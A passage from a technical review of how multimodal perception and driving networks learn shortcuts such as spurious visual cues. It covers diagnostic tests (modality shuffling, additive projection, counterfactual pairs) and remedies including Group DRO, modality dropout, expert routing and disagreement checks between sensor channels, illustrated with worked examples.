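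*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a feature responding to similar-looking images does not prove that it affects the model's output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses and tests them by changing them. Features can also be incomplete. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue that standard sparse autoencoders split one concept into pieces because they treat the patches of an image as unrelated. Their version takes neighbouring patches into account, and it recovered planted concepts better in 96% of comparisons on average.

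*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for suspicious features. Its method compares how strongly a network connects a feature to a class with how often the two appear together in a set of images, and flags strong connections between pairs that rarely appear together. The images must be free of the bias being tested, because if most of them show pedestrians at shelters, the method won't flag the link between the two.

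### Removing or shuffling a modality

Engineers often want to know first which sensor a fused network relies on. The simplest test is to blank one sensor's data, but part of the drop in accuracy can come from the unfamiliar input, as with BEVFusion.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, instead replace one modality with the same modality from another test example chosen at random. Every picture is then an ordinary picture, but it no longer helps with the example it accompanies. The score is

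perceptual score = (normal accuracy − accuracy after shuffling) / Z

Z, which makes scores comparable, is either the model's normal accuracy or the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

Shuffling the pictures lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, from 69.0% to 36.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.4%, so the model used the pictures. Another model, CSS, scored 83.1% on yes-or-no questions with the right pictures and 82.5% with shuffled ones, so it hardly used the pictures for these questions.

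Researchers can use the score to find a specific shortcut. In the SocialIQ dataset, a model has to decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is correct. Shuffling the videos lowered one model's accuracy by about 1 point, while shuffling the answers lowered it by 8. Gat and colleagues trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone, and it reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for the model that also received the video and the question. Correct answers tended to sound positive, and an existing sentiment classifier reached 66.7% without training on the dataset.

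Shuffling is a less fair test when the modalities describe the same physical scene, because a car would not normally receive a camera image of one street with LiDAR points from another. Swapping data only between frames with similar speed, weather and road layout would reduce the mismatch. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that swaps within a class can affect accuracy differently from swaps between classes, and that the two effects can cancel out.

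Rare objects can also make these scores misleading. Suppose pedestrians occupy 5% of the places that a detector checks, and it judges every place correctly from the camera alone. After random shuffling, the camera data still comes from a place with the same correct answer 90.5% of the time, so accuracy falls by only 9.5 points. Dividing that drop by normal accuracy gives a score of 0.095, while dividing it by the 5-point gap between normal accuracy and the accuracy of always answering "no pedestrian" gives 1.9, even though the detector depends entirely on its camera in both cases. Measuring missed pedestrians separately would be clearer.

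### The additive projection

Shuffling does not show whether a network combines its modalities or simply adds up separate evidence from each. Hessel and Lee (2020) developed a test for this in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* It runs the network on every possible pairing of the two modalities in a test set. For one real pair, it then calculates

additive score = average score with this camera image + average score with this LiDAR scan − average score over all pairs

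One test replaces the network's scores with their closest approximation as a sum of one camera term and one LiDAR term. If accuracy stays the same, the network's correct answers did not depend on interactions between the two modalities.

Suppose a network gives a braking score of 4 when the camera shows a lorry and the LiDAR shows an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The test set has one frame with both and one with neither. For the frame with both, both averages are 2 and the average over all four pairings is 1, so the additive score is 3. For the empty frame, the additive score is −1. These scores differ from the network's, but a threshold of 2 would still give the right decision in both frames.

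On artificial data that required interaction, Hessel and Lee found that the projection reduced a network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, near chance. On a set of questions about pictures, it reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On six of seven tasks with social media posts, however, the projection made almost no difference to the best model's performance, even though that model could represent interactions.

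The score can stay unchanged even when the network has no shortcut. For example, the network described earlier rejects a pedestrian printed on a bus by adding +4 from the camera and −5 from the LiDAR, which requires no interaction between the two. The test also needs N² runs for N examples, or 250,000 for 500 frames, and most of these runs use mismatched camera and LiDAR inputs.

### Matched counterfactual pairs

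A matched counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in only one fact, like the CARLA scenes with and without an obstacle. To test for a shortcut, engineers need to change the spurious cue and the core cue separately. A pedestrian detection should persist when they remove a nearby bus shelter and disappear when they remove the pedestrian.

Control edits show how much of a response comes from the editing itself. Chembu and colleagues call objects "dormant" if they are visible but do not currently affect driving. Erasing one should leave the planned path unchanged, so any change in the path gives a baseline for other edits. If the network uses random numbers, the runs with and without the edit should use the same ones.

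The main difficulty with edited inputs is making them realistic, because the network can respond to traces the edit leaves. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from driving videos, tracking each object through every frame and camera that showed it. Five people rated three editing programs for realism and for how well they removed the object and its visual effects. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for the others, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. Manalu and colleagues then discarded flawed edits, such as those that removed a vehicle but left the red glare of its tail lights.

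Tests of fused systems need matching edits in every sensor's data. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian's LiDAR points, the points on the wall behind still have a gap where the body blocked the laser, and the network might recognise the pedestrian from that gap. The engineer also has to fill in the points that the laser would have measured on the wall.

A simulator can produce consistent data for all the sensors, but the network may respond differently to simulated scenes than to real ones. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines a further weakness in learned simulators that generate video of what would have followed if the car had acted differently. Because these models receive only what happened before the action, they can produce convincing video that leaves out a later event, such as another car cutting in. The generated video then differs from the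 recording in more than the car's action. Using both edited recordings and simulation is safer because they have different flaws.

### A detector with conflicting results

Suppose a fused detector reports a pedestrian when this score is positive:

score = 4 × (shelter in the LiDAR data) + 1 × (body in the camera image) − 2.5

Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Engineers test the detector on 1,000 places, then remove each sensor by setting its cue to 0:

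| Scene | Places | Normal score | Without LiDAR | Without camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a shelter | 475 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pedestrian on an open road | 25 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Empty shelter | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty road | 475 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Accuracy** | 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 95% |

Removing the LiDAR input reduces accuracy to chance, and shuffling it would do the same on average. Removing the camera input changes no decisions. An engineer might find the model's reliance on LiDAR reassuring, because LiDAR measures solid objects directly and should be good at finding people.

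A probe finds the pedestrian in the detector's internal features every time, because the camera branch encodes the pedestrian's body. The engineer should still check the probe on the 50 unusual places, since a probe that had learned to detect the shelter instead would be right 95% of the time.

The matched pairs show that the detector relies more on the shelter than on the pedestrian. When the engineer erases a pedestrian at a shelter from both sensors' data, the score falls only from 2.5 to 1.5, so the detector still reports a person. When the engineer erases only the shelter, the score falls to −1.5 and the detector misses the pedestrian.

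The results are compatible because each test measures something different. Removal shows that the decision depends on LiDAR, and the pairs show that the LiDAR cue is the shelter. The probe shows that the camera branch already recognises pedestrians but has too little influence on the score. If the probe had failed on the unusual places, the engineer would also have reason to suspect the camera encoder. If the detector had responded correctly to both edits, there would be no evidence of this shortcut, though its dependence on LiDAR would still matter if that sensor failed.

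| Method | Requirement | What it shows | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by subgroup | Labels for the cue and enough rare examples | Where accuracy is low | Cues nobody has labelled |
| Explanation maps, alone or clustered | Access to the network and a person to interpret them | Image regions that may matter | Diffuse cues, and false alarms |
| Probes and CAVs | Examples labelled by concept | Whether a concept is present in the activations; CAVs also estimate its influence | Confusion with correlated concepts |
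| ICON | A set of labelled concepts | How much each concept explains, given the others | Missing concepts and nonlinear encoding |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations from many images | Possible concepts to test | Whether a feature affects the output |
| Removing or shuffling a modality | Separate inputs for each modality | Dependence on a modality | Which cue within it matters |
| Additive projection | Network scores for all pairings | Whether interactions improve accuracy | Shortcuts within one modality |
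| Matched counterfactual pairs | A suspected cue and realistic edits | The effect of changing that cue | Cues nobody thought to change |

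## Training methods and system designs that reduce shortcut use

Once a test has shown that a network relies on a shortcut, developers can change its training objective, its data, its inputs or the system around it. Most of these remedies help to some degree, but many need something hard to get, such as labels for the spurious cue. Researchers have tested the remedies for fused networks mainly with a sensor missing or damaged, which is a different problem from a misleading cue in a working sensor.

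### Retraining a single network

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a rule that fails on a small group costs little. Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst group instead. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define that loss as

worst-group loss = maximum over groups g of (average loss on examples in g)

In the earlier set of 1,000 cow and camel images, the 50 with switched backgrounds form the small groups. Suppose the background rule has a loss of 0.05 on the familiar images and 3 on the switched ones, while a noisy shape rule has a loss of 0.3 on all of them. Ordinary training selects the background rule because its average loss is lower, about 0.2. Group-robust training compares worst-group losses, which are 3 for background and 0.3 for shape, so it selects the shape rule despite the higher loss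 on familiar images.

The best-known version is Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), from the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. It needs a group label for every training and validation image. A large network can meet the objective by memorising the small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues combined Group DRO with strong regularisation and early stopping. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is set by the developer. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392, which gives the smaller group more priority in training.

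In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, a method that needs less computation. It freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work only if the earlier layers have learned the core cue and the last layer gives it too little weight. The pedestrian detector described earlier is such a case, since it gives the bus shelter a weight of 4 and the body a weight of 1. In a balanced dataset the shelter does not predict a pedestrian, so retraining could move the weight from the shelter to the body without changing the features.

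Delzer and Bender compared these methods with newer ones when data is scarce. In four of the five tasks below, they trained a ResNet-18 on 800 images in which the spurious cue matched the class 98% of the time, so each of the rarest groups had only 8 training images. The follicle task used a medical dataset as it was. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Task and spurious cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Penalty on the cue | Edited images |
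|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colouring from each hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

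The penalty method, RR-ClArC, finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious cue and penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data instead. An image generator edits each picture until the network changes its answer. If the true class is still the same, the edited picture is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if a brighter background makes the network classify a dark square as bright, training on the edited picture with the label "dark" teaches the network to ignore the background.

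CFKD had the best results overall, but it had the advantage of using a network trained on unbiased data. The method needs someone to judge whether an edit changed the true class, and the network did this in place of a human expert. CFKD also required the most computation. On a second version of the cancer task, with a different pattern of correlation, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

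CFKD also retrained only the last layer. On the squares it reached 88.3%, while last-layer retraining on 32 balanced images reached 4.8% from the same starting network. The frozen features must therefore already have contained the square's brightness, which is good evidence that a network can learn a core cue but give it too little weight.

Delzer and Bender took the 32 balanced images from the network's own training set because they did not want to give one method extra data. The network already classified all of them correctly, so there was little error to learn from. With 93 images per group in the follicle task, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. Its poor results elsewhere are due more to the shortage of fresh examples than to the method itself.

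All the methods except CFKD need group labels. When Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups by clustering explanation maps with SpRAy, they got usable labels for only five of nine datasets, and some of those took extensive tuning.

Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites this finding from Li and others, who published it in 2023. The two-cue linear model shows how it can happen. Suppose there is a core cue of size 1 and two spurious cues, A of size 5 and B of size 3, and all three agree in training. A cue's share of the output is proportional to the square of its size:

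| Training data | Core cue | Spurious cue A | Spurious cue B | Output if only B reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cues agree | 3% | 71% | 26% | 0.49 |
| A no longer predicts the label | 10% | 0% | 90% | −0.80 |

Suppose a model relies on a core cue and two shortcuts, A and B. When B points to the wrong label, the model still answers correctly because A and the core cue together outweigh B. After developers break the link between A and the label, the model gets the same case wrong. A worst-group score based only on A would show an improvement and miss this failure, so developers need to test for other shortcuts again after each repair.

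### Changing what a driving policy learns from

Developers can remove the inputs that let a driving policy learn the copying shortcut. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale hid the car's past motion in some training examples, so the network had to plan from the road in those cases.

Hiding the history in some training examples gives the policy a fallback, but it may keep copying whenever the history is available. In the earlier 1,000-frame recording, copying was wrong on 1% of frames and a rule based on the road was wrong on 2%. If developers hid the history in half of the examples, a network that used the road when the history was missing and copied when it was present would have an error of 1.5%, compared with 2% if it used the road every time.

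Permanently withholding the information prevents the policy from relying on it, but can also remove something the policy needs. The one-image policies of Wen and colleagues did much worse without a speed reading. VLG-Drive kept its scores when its developers removed the text description of past motion, so more capable planners may depend less on this information.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, keep ego state but separate it from perception. They argue that VAD, the planner they build on, mixes ego state into its bird's-eye-view features too early, so it can plan without relying on the scene. Their version, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One plans from camera features computed without ego state, the other plans with ego state, and another module combines the two plans.

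They tested both planners in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, with false speed readings. The table gives the driving score, where higher is better:

| Speed reading | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Halved | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Raised by half | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Set to zero | 14.6 | 19.9 |

AdaptiveAD scored higher than VAD in every row, but setting the speed reading to zero lowered each planner's score by about 30 points, leaving AdaptiveAD with 40% of its normal score and VAD with 33%. AdaptiveAD clearly drives better on this benchmark, but the closed-loop evidence that it depends less on ego state is modest. The open-loop results on nuScenes are more favourable. Setting the speed to zero there raised VAD's path error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and AdaptiveAD's from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. Neither test shows how the planners respond to an obstacle, and some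 decline is expected because any planner needs to know its speed.

Without ego state, the scene branch's features for moving objects became blurred. The two-branch design alone lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15% but raised the path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. Tang and colleagues addressed the blur by training the scene branch to imitate features from the other branch, which brought the path error to 0.58 metres and the collision rate to 0.08%. They acknowledge that this could reintroduce ego state into the scene branch but consider the effect negligible. The module that combines the plans is also trained on the recorded path, so it could still learn to give more weight to the ego-state branch.

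#### Corrective data

Developers can instead add situations in which copying gives the wrong answer. *ChauffeurNet* did this by disturbing recorded drives so that the car had to recover. DAgger does it by having an expert provide the correct actions where the policy makes mistakes, but its gains in driving were small in the experiments described earlier. These labels are also expensive if the expert is a person, who has to decide how to steer a car that the policy is driving.

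#### Closed-loop reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on rewards instead of recorded actions. The policy drives in a simulator that rewards progress and penalizes collisions or leaving the road, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Developers use both hand-built simulators such as CARLA and photorealistic reconstructions of recorded drives.

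Reinforcement learning should be effective against inertia, because a car that stays still at a green light receives no reward while it waits. The training data also covers the situations that the policy's own mistakes create.

The reward penalises only shortcuts that fail inside the simulator. If every simulated pedestrian crosses beside a bus shelter, a policy that brakes at shelters avoids as many collisions as one that recognises people. It loses a little time at empty shelters, but the difference in reward is small if there are few of them. In a real case, closed-loop driving did not expose the shortcut used by the CARLA models that steered towards the next target point. Those models learned by imitation, but the shortcut raised their closed-loop scores, so a reward based on those scores would probably have reinforced it too.

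A simulator can also create new shortcuts. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the policy can learn to cut in. If developers paste obstacles into reconstructed scenes, the policy can learn to brake for visual traces of the pasting. Closed-loop training probably removes copying that leaves the car stuck, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the policy from relying on a visual cue that holds throughout the simulator. Testing the policy on matched pairs in a different simulator, or on edited real recordings, would show whether it relies on such a cue.

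### Training fused networks to use every sensor

#### Modality dropout and per-sensor experts

Modality dropout applies the idea of hiding history to sensors. In each training step, developers remove all data from one sensor with some probability, so the network has to detect objects from the remaining sensor data. The CMT detector is trained this way.

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called MoME (mixture of multi-modal experts). It has three decoders, which turn features into bounding boxes. One uses LiDAR features, one uses camera features and one uses both. A small network called a router examines the features around each candidate object's position and sends the object to one of the three decoders.

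The developers first train the three decoders with all sensors working, each on its own loss. They then freeze the decoders and train the router, removing the LiDAR in a third of cases and the cameras in another third. The router should select the camera decoder when the LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras are missing, and the decoder for both otherwise.

Park and colleagues compared MoME with other detectors on nuScenes. The BEVFusion in the table is the version by Liu and colleagues, and the scores are mAP:

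| Detector | All data | No LiDAR | No cameras | LiDAR covers 120° | Simulated mud on lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 22.0 | 64.8 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 67.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The best three detectors are within a point of each other when all sensors work, so robustness to a missing sensor need not reduce accuracy. But BEVFusion lost more than ten points on clean data when Zhang and colleagues added random sensor removal without changing the design. Their Grace-BEV repair avoided this loss. MoME takes 274 milliseconds per frame, only 4 more than the single-decoder baseline.

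MoME's largest lead over CMT is with the restricted LiDAR. Its router handles each position separately, so it can use the camera decoder only where laser points are missing. The router sent 62% of candidates to the camera decoder in that test and 92% when the LiDAR failed completely. A detector that works well without a sensor is not necessarily the best when a sensor is partly obscured. With mud on the lenses, SparseFusion did better than both CMT and MoME, even though it detects nothing without LiDAR.

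The router's training is also limited because its labels identify missing sensors but never working sensors that are misleading. With healthy sensors, the router sent 94% of candidates to the decoder that uses both. The share was 99% in fog and at night, when at least one sensor gives poorer data. That decoder learned from one loss on combined features, so it can contain the same shortcuts as any other jointly trained detector.

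#### A separate loss for each modality

Another approach tries to prevent weak encoders. Each encoder gets its own output layer and its own loss, so it must still learn when the other modality has already made the fused error small. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, add a refinement called MIMO, which concentrates on the modality that is furthest behind:

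total loss = fused loss + λ × maximum over modalities of (current loss − best achievable loss)

If the camera's loss is 0.2 and could reach 0.1, and the LiDAR's loss is 0.9 and could reach 0.4, their gaps are 0.1 and 0.5. The LiDAR has the larger gap, so the extra term trains its encoder. The actual method uses a smooth approximation of the maximum, which makes the loss easier to minimise.

Fernando and colleagues tested several methods on CREMA-D, the clips of actors expressing emotions. The fourth row is the method of Peng and colleagues, which adjusts the size of each encoder's updates to hold back the dominant modality:

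| Training | Fused accuracy | Sound alone | Pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | – | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary joint training | 60.3% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| Joint training, equally weighted losses | 65.5% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Joint training, adjusted updates | 74.5% | 53.8% | 47.8% |
| MIMO | 76.0% | 55.6% | 59.8% |

Equally weighted losses repaired the picture encoder almost completely, but fused accuracy rose by only about 5 points. MIMO's encoders were no better on their own, yet its fused accuracy was 10 points higher. A fused network therefore needs good encoders and must also learn to combine them well.

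MIMO also led on two other video datasets, scoring 69.1% against 60.8% for ordinary joint training on VGG-Sound and 69.6% against 59.8% on Kinetics-Sound. On UR-Funny, a dataset for detecting humour from text, sound and pictures, it raised the score only from 63.1% to 64.5%, and a text-only network scored 63.7%. MIMO adds little computation. On CREMA-D, its balancing step took about an eighth as long as that of MMPareto, a rival method that scored 68.7%. None of these tests used driving data, and MIMO covers only late fusion.

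A separate loss helps less when the branches exchange information before their outputs, as they did in the gesture and digit networks of Wu and colleagues.

#### Balancing the speed of learning

Wu and colleagues responded by controlling how fast the network learns from each modality. For any group of weights, they measure

learning speed = sum over training steps of (size of gradient² / size of weights²)

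For each branch, the algorithm computes the ratio between the learning speed of the weights that bring in the other modality and that of the branch's own encoder. If the ratios differ too much between branches, the algorithm takes five corrective steps. During those steps, the branch for the neglected modality receives only an average signal from the fusion layers, so it has to learn from its own sensor.

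This method raised accuracy from 45.3% to 91.0% on the coloured and grey digits. Choosing between normal and corrective steps at random, without measuring speed, reached 74.1%. RUBi, an earlier method designed to stop models from answering questions about pictures using only the question, did not help, reaching 44.8%. Where both modalities stayed reliable, the method raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.8% to 80.2% on gestures and from 90.1% to 91.4% on 3D objects.

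Of the fusion experiments in this section, only the digit experiment kept both images intact and changed just the meaning of the colour. The others removed or damaged data, or measured accuracy on ordinary test sets. The algorithm gave more training to the neglected modality, which happened to be the grey images, without detecting that colour was unreliable. If the network had started by favouring the grey images, the same algorithm would have strengthened the coloured branch. Balancing sensors therefore protects against a shortcut only when the neglected sensor carries the more reliable cue.

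#### Weighting sensors by their estimated reliability

Some detectors estimate, at each place on the grid, how far to trust each sensor. *MambaFusion* combines modality dropout with such weights. It computes a preference g for the camera from signals such as the density of laser points, the uncertainty of the camera's depth estimate and the distance from the car. It also estimates a variance for each sensor, and the camera's share is

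(g / camera variance) / (g / camera variance + (1 − g) / LiDAR variance)

With g at 0.5, a camera variance of 4 and a LiDAR variance of 1, the camera's share is 20%.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, teach a driving model to recognise damage explicitly. They add artificial faults to the training data, such as mud, glare, false laser returns or a blocked sector of the LiDAR, and record how badly each fault damages each cell. For most outputs, the target is

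log uncertainty of damaged cell = log uncertainty of clean cell + 3 × damage

where damage runs from 0 to 1. A destroyed cell should therefore have about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one, and a half-damaged cell about 4.5 times. The model then reduces the weight of uncertain cells and shifts weight towards the healthier sensor, although each sensor's overall share never falls below 15%.

They tested the model in closed-loop driving in CARLA, with faults that lasted for a whole route. They compared it with TransFuser, which mixes camera and LiDAR features without estimating damage:

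| Damaged sensor | TransFuser driving score | Score with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

This is more realistic than removing a sensor, because damaged sensors often still deliver data. The comparison does not show whether fusion was better than ignoring the damaged sensor, since no model received data from the healthy sensor alone. The test faults also came from the same catalogue as the training faults, though some were more severe. If TransFuser was not trained with those faults, part of the gain comes from the training data rather than the weights.

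When the camera's colours shifted, the model's uncertainty rose to only 1.1 times its clean value. A misleading cue, such as a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus, would be even harder to detect. The picture is sharp and undamaged, so the training target for its cells is the same low uncertainty as for a real person.

Researchers could test a fusion remedy against a misleading cue by training two versions of a detector, one with the remedy and one without, on scenes where pedestrians nearly always stand beside bus shelters. They would then test both versions, with every sensor working, on pedestrians on open roads and on empty shelters. If the version with the remedy lost less accuracy, that would be evidence that the remedy reduces shortcut use.

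### Separate channels and disagreement checks

Training each sensor's model separately prevents one sensor from suppressing what the network learns from another. A camera model trained alone can still mistake a printed pedestrian for a real one, but a LiDAR model trained alone detects a flat surface, so the car can identify the conflict. This design requires a second complete perception system and, in tests by Cao and colleagues, was somewhat less accurate in familiar conditions.

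The simplest way to settle a conflict between models is to use the more confident model's output, but separately trained models may not share a confidence scale. Park and colleagues tried this with MoME's decoders before adding the router. Choosing outputs by confidence gave 33.4 mAP on clean data, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder. Those decoders shared their sensor encoders, so the result applies only loosely to independent channels, but it shows that choosing by uncalibrated confidence can greatly reduce detection accuracy. Before comparing confidence across models, developers would have to adjust each one so that, for example, its detections at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

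A learned arbiter could choose between conflicting sensors instead, but it brings back some of the risk of shortcut learning. If the camera is right in nearly every conflict in the training data, the arbiter can learn to favor the camera regardless of the input. A fixed rule is cruder, but engineers can calculate its consequences.

A car cannot react to every disagreement between its detectors. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, 31% of the labelled objects were found by only one of the two detectors, so a street with 20 objects would produce about six disagreements at once. The check therefore has to focus on objects that would change the car's path.

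#### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an obstacle that requires braking appears once an hour. Each channel misses one in 1,000 of these obstacles and reports a false one in the car's path every 10 hours. If the channels' errors are independent, an optimistic assumption for the reasons given earlier, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Use one channel | One per 1,000 hours | One per 10 hours |
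| Brake if either channel reports an obstacle | One per million hours | One per 5 hours |
| Brake only if both report it | One per 500 hours | Very rare |

Braking when either channel reports an obstacle is the safest rule here, but it doubles the false alarms. If one false braking in 20,000 led to a rear-end collision, there would be one such collision per 100,000 hours, ten times the rate of missed obstacles. Most of the remaining collisions would then come from false alarms, but the car would still be far safer than with one channel.

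False alarms also put pressure on developers to make a system less responsive. Uber's developers had built a one-second delay before emergency braking into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, because they were concerned about false alarms. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in that time.

#### A graded response

The car can collect more evidence before deciding whether to brake hard or ignore a report. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second when one channel reports an obstacle 60 metres ahead. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop it in 37.5 metres, so it has 1.5 seconds before it must start gentle braking. Slowing slightly in the meantime gives it longer and does little harm if the report is false. If the report first appears at 30 metres, the car must brake harder. At 6 metres per second squared it needs about 19 metres to stop,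 which leaves three-quarters of a second to collect evidence.

When channels disagree, the right response depends on the distance and speed as well as on which channel is more reliable. If the disagreement persists, or one channel stops producing output, the car can slow down for the rest of the trip or pull over. The model by Tao and colleagues outputs an uncertainty for its whole path, which increases when the sensors are badly damaged and could also trigger these responses. The fused network itself produces that uncertainty, so it may stay low when the network confidently relies on a misleading cue.

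A separate channel can also act on the path directly. For example, Cercola and colleagues steered Alpamayo-1.5's path generator with an obstacle's exact position. In a real car, a detector would have to supply that position, and a false detection would make the car brake unnecessarily.

Disagreements between the two channels are also useful offline, where a false alarm takes up only an engineer's time. Developers can run both channels over recorded drives, label the conflicts and add them to the training data. This finds cases such as printed images of pedestrians, but not pedestrians that both channels miss because no bus shelter is nearby. To find those, developers still have to suspect that the channels rely on bus shelters and test for it.
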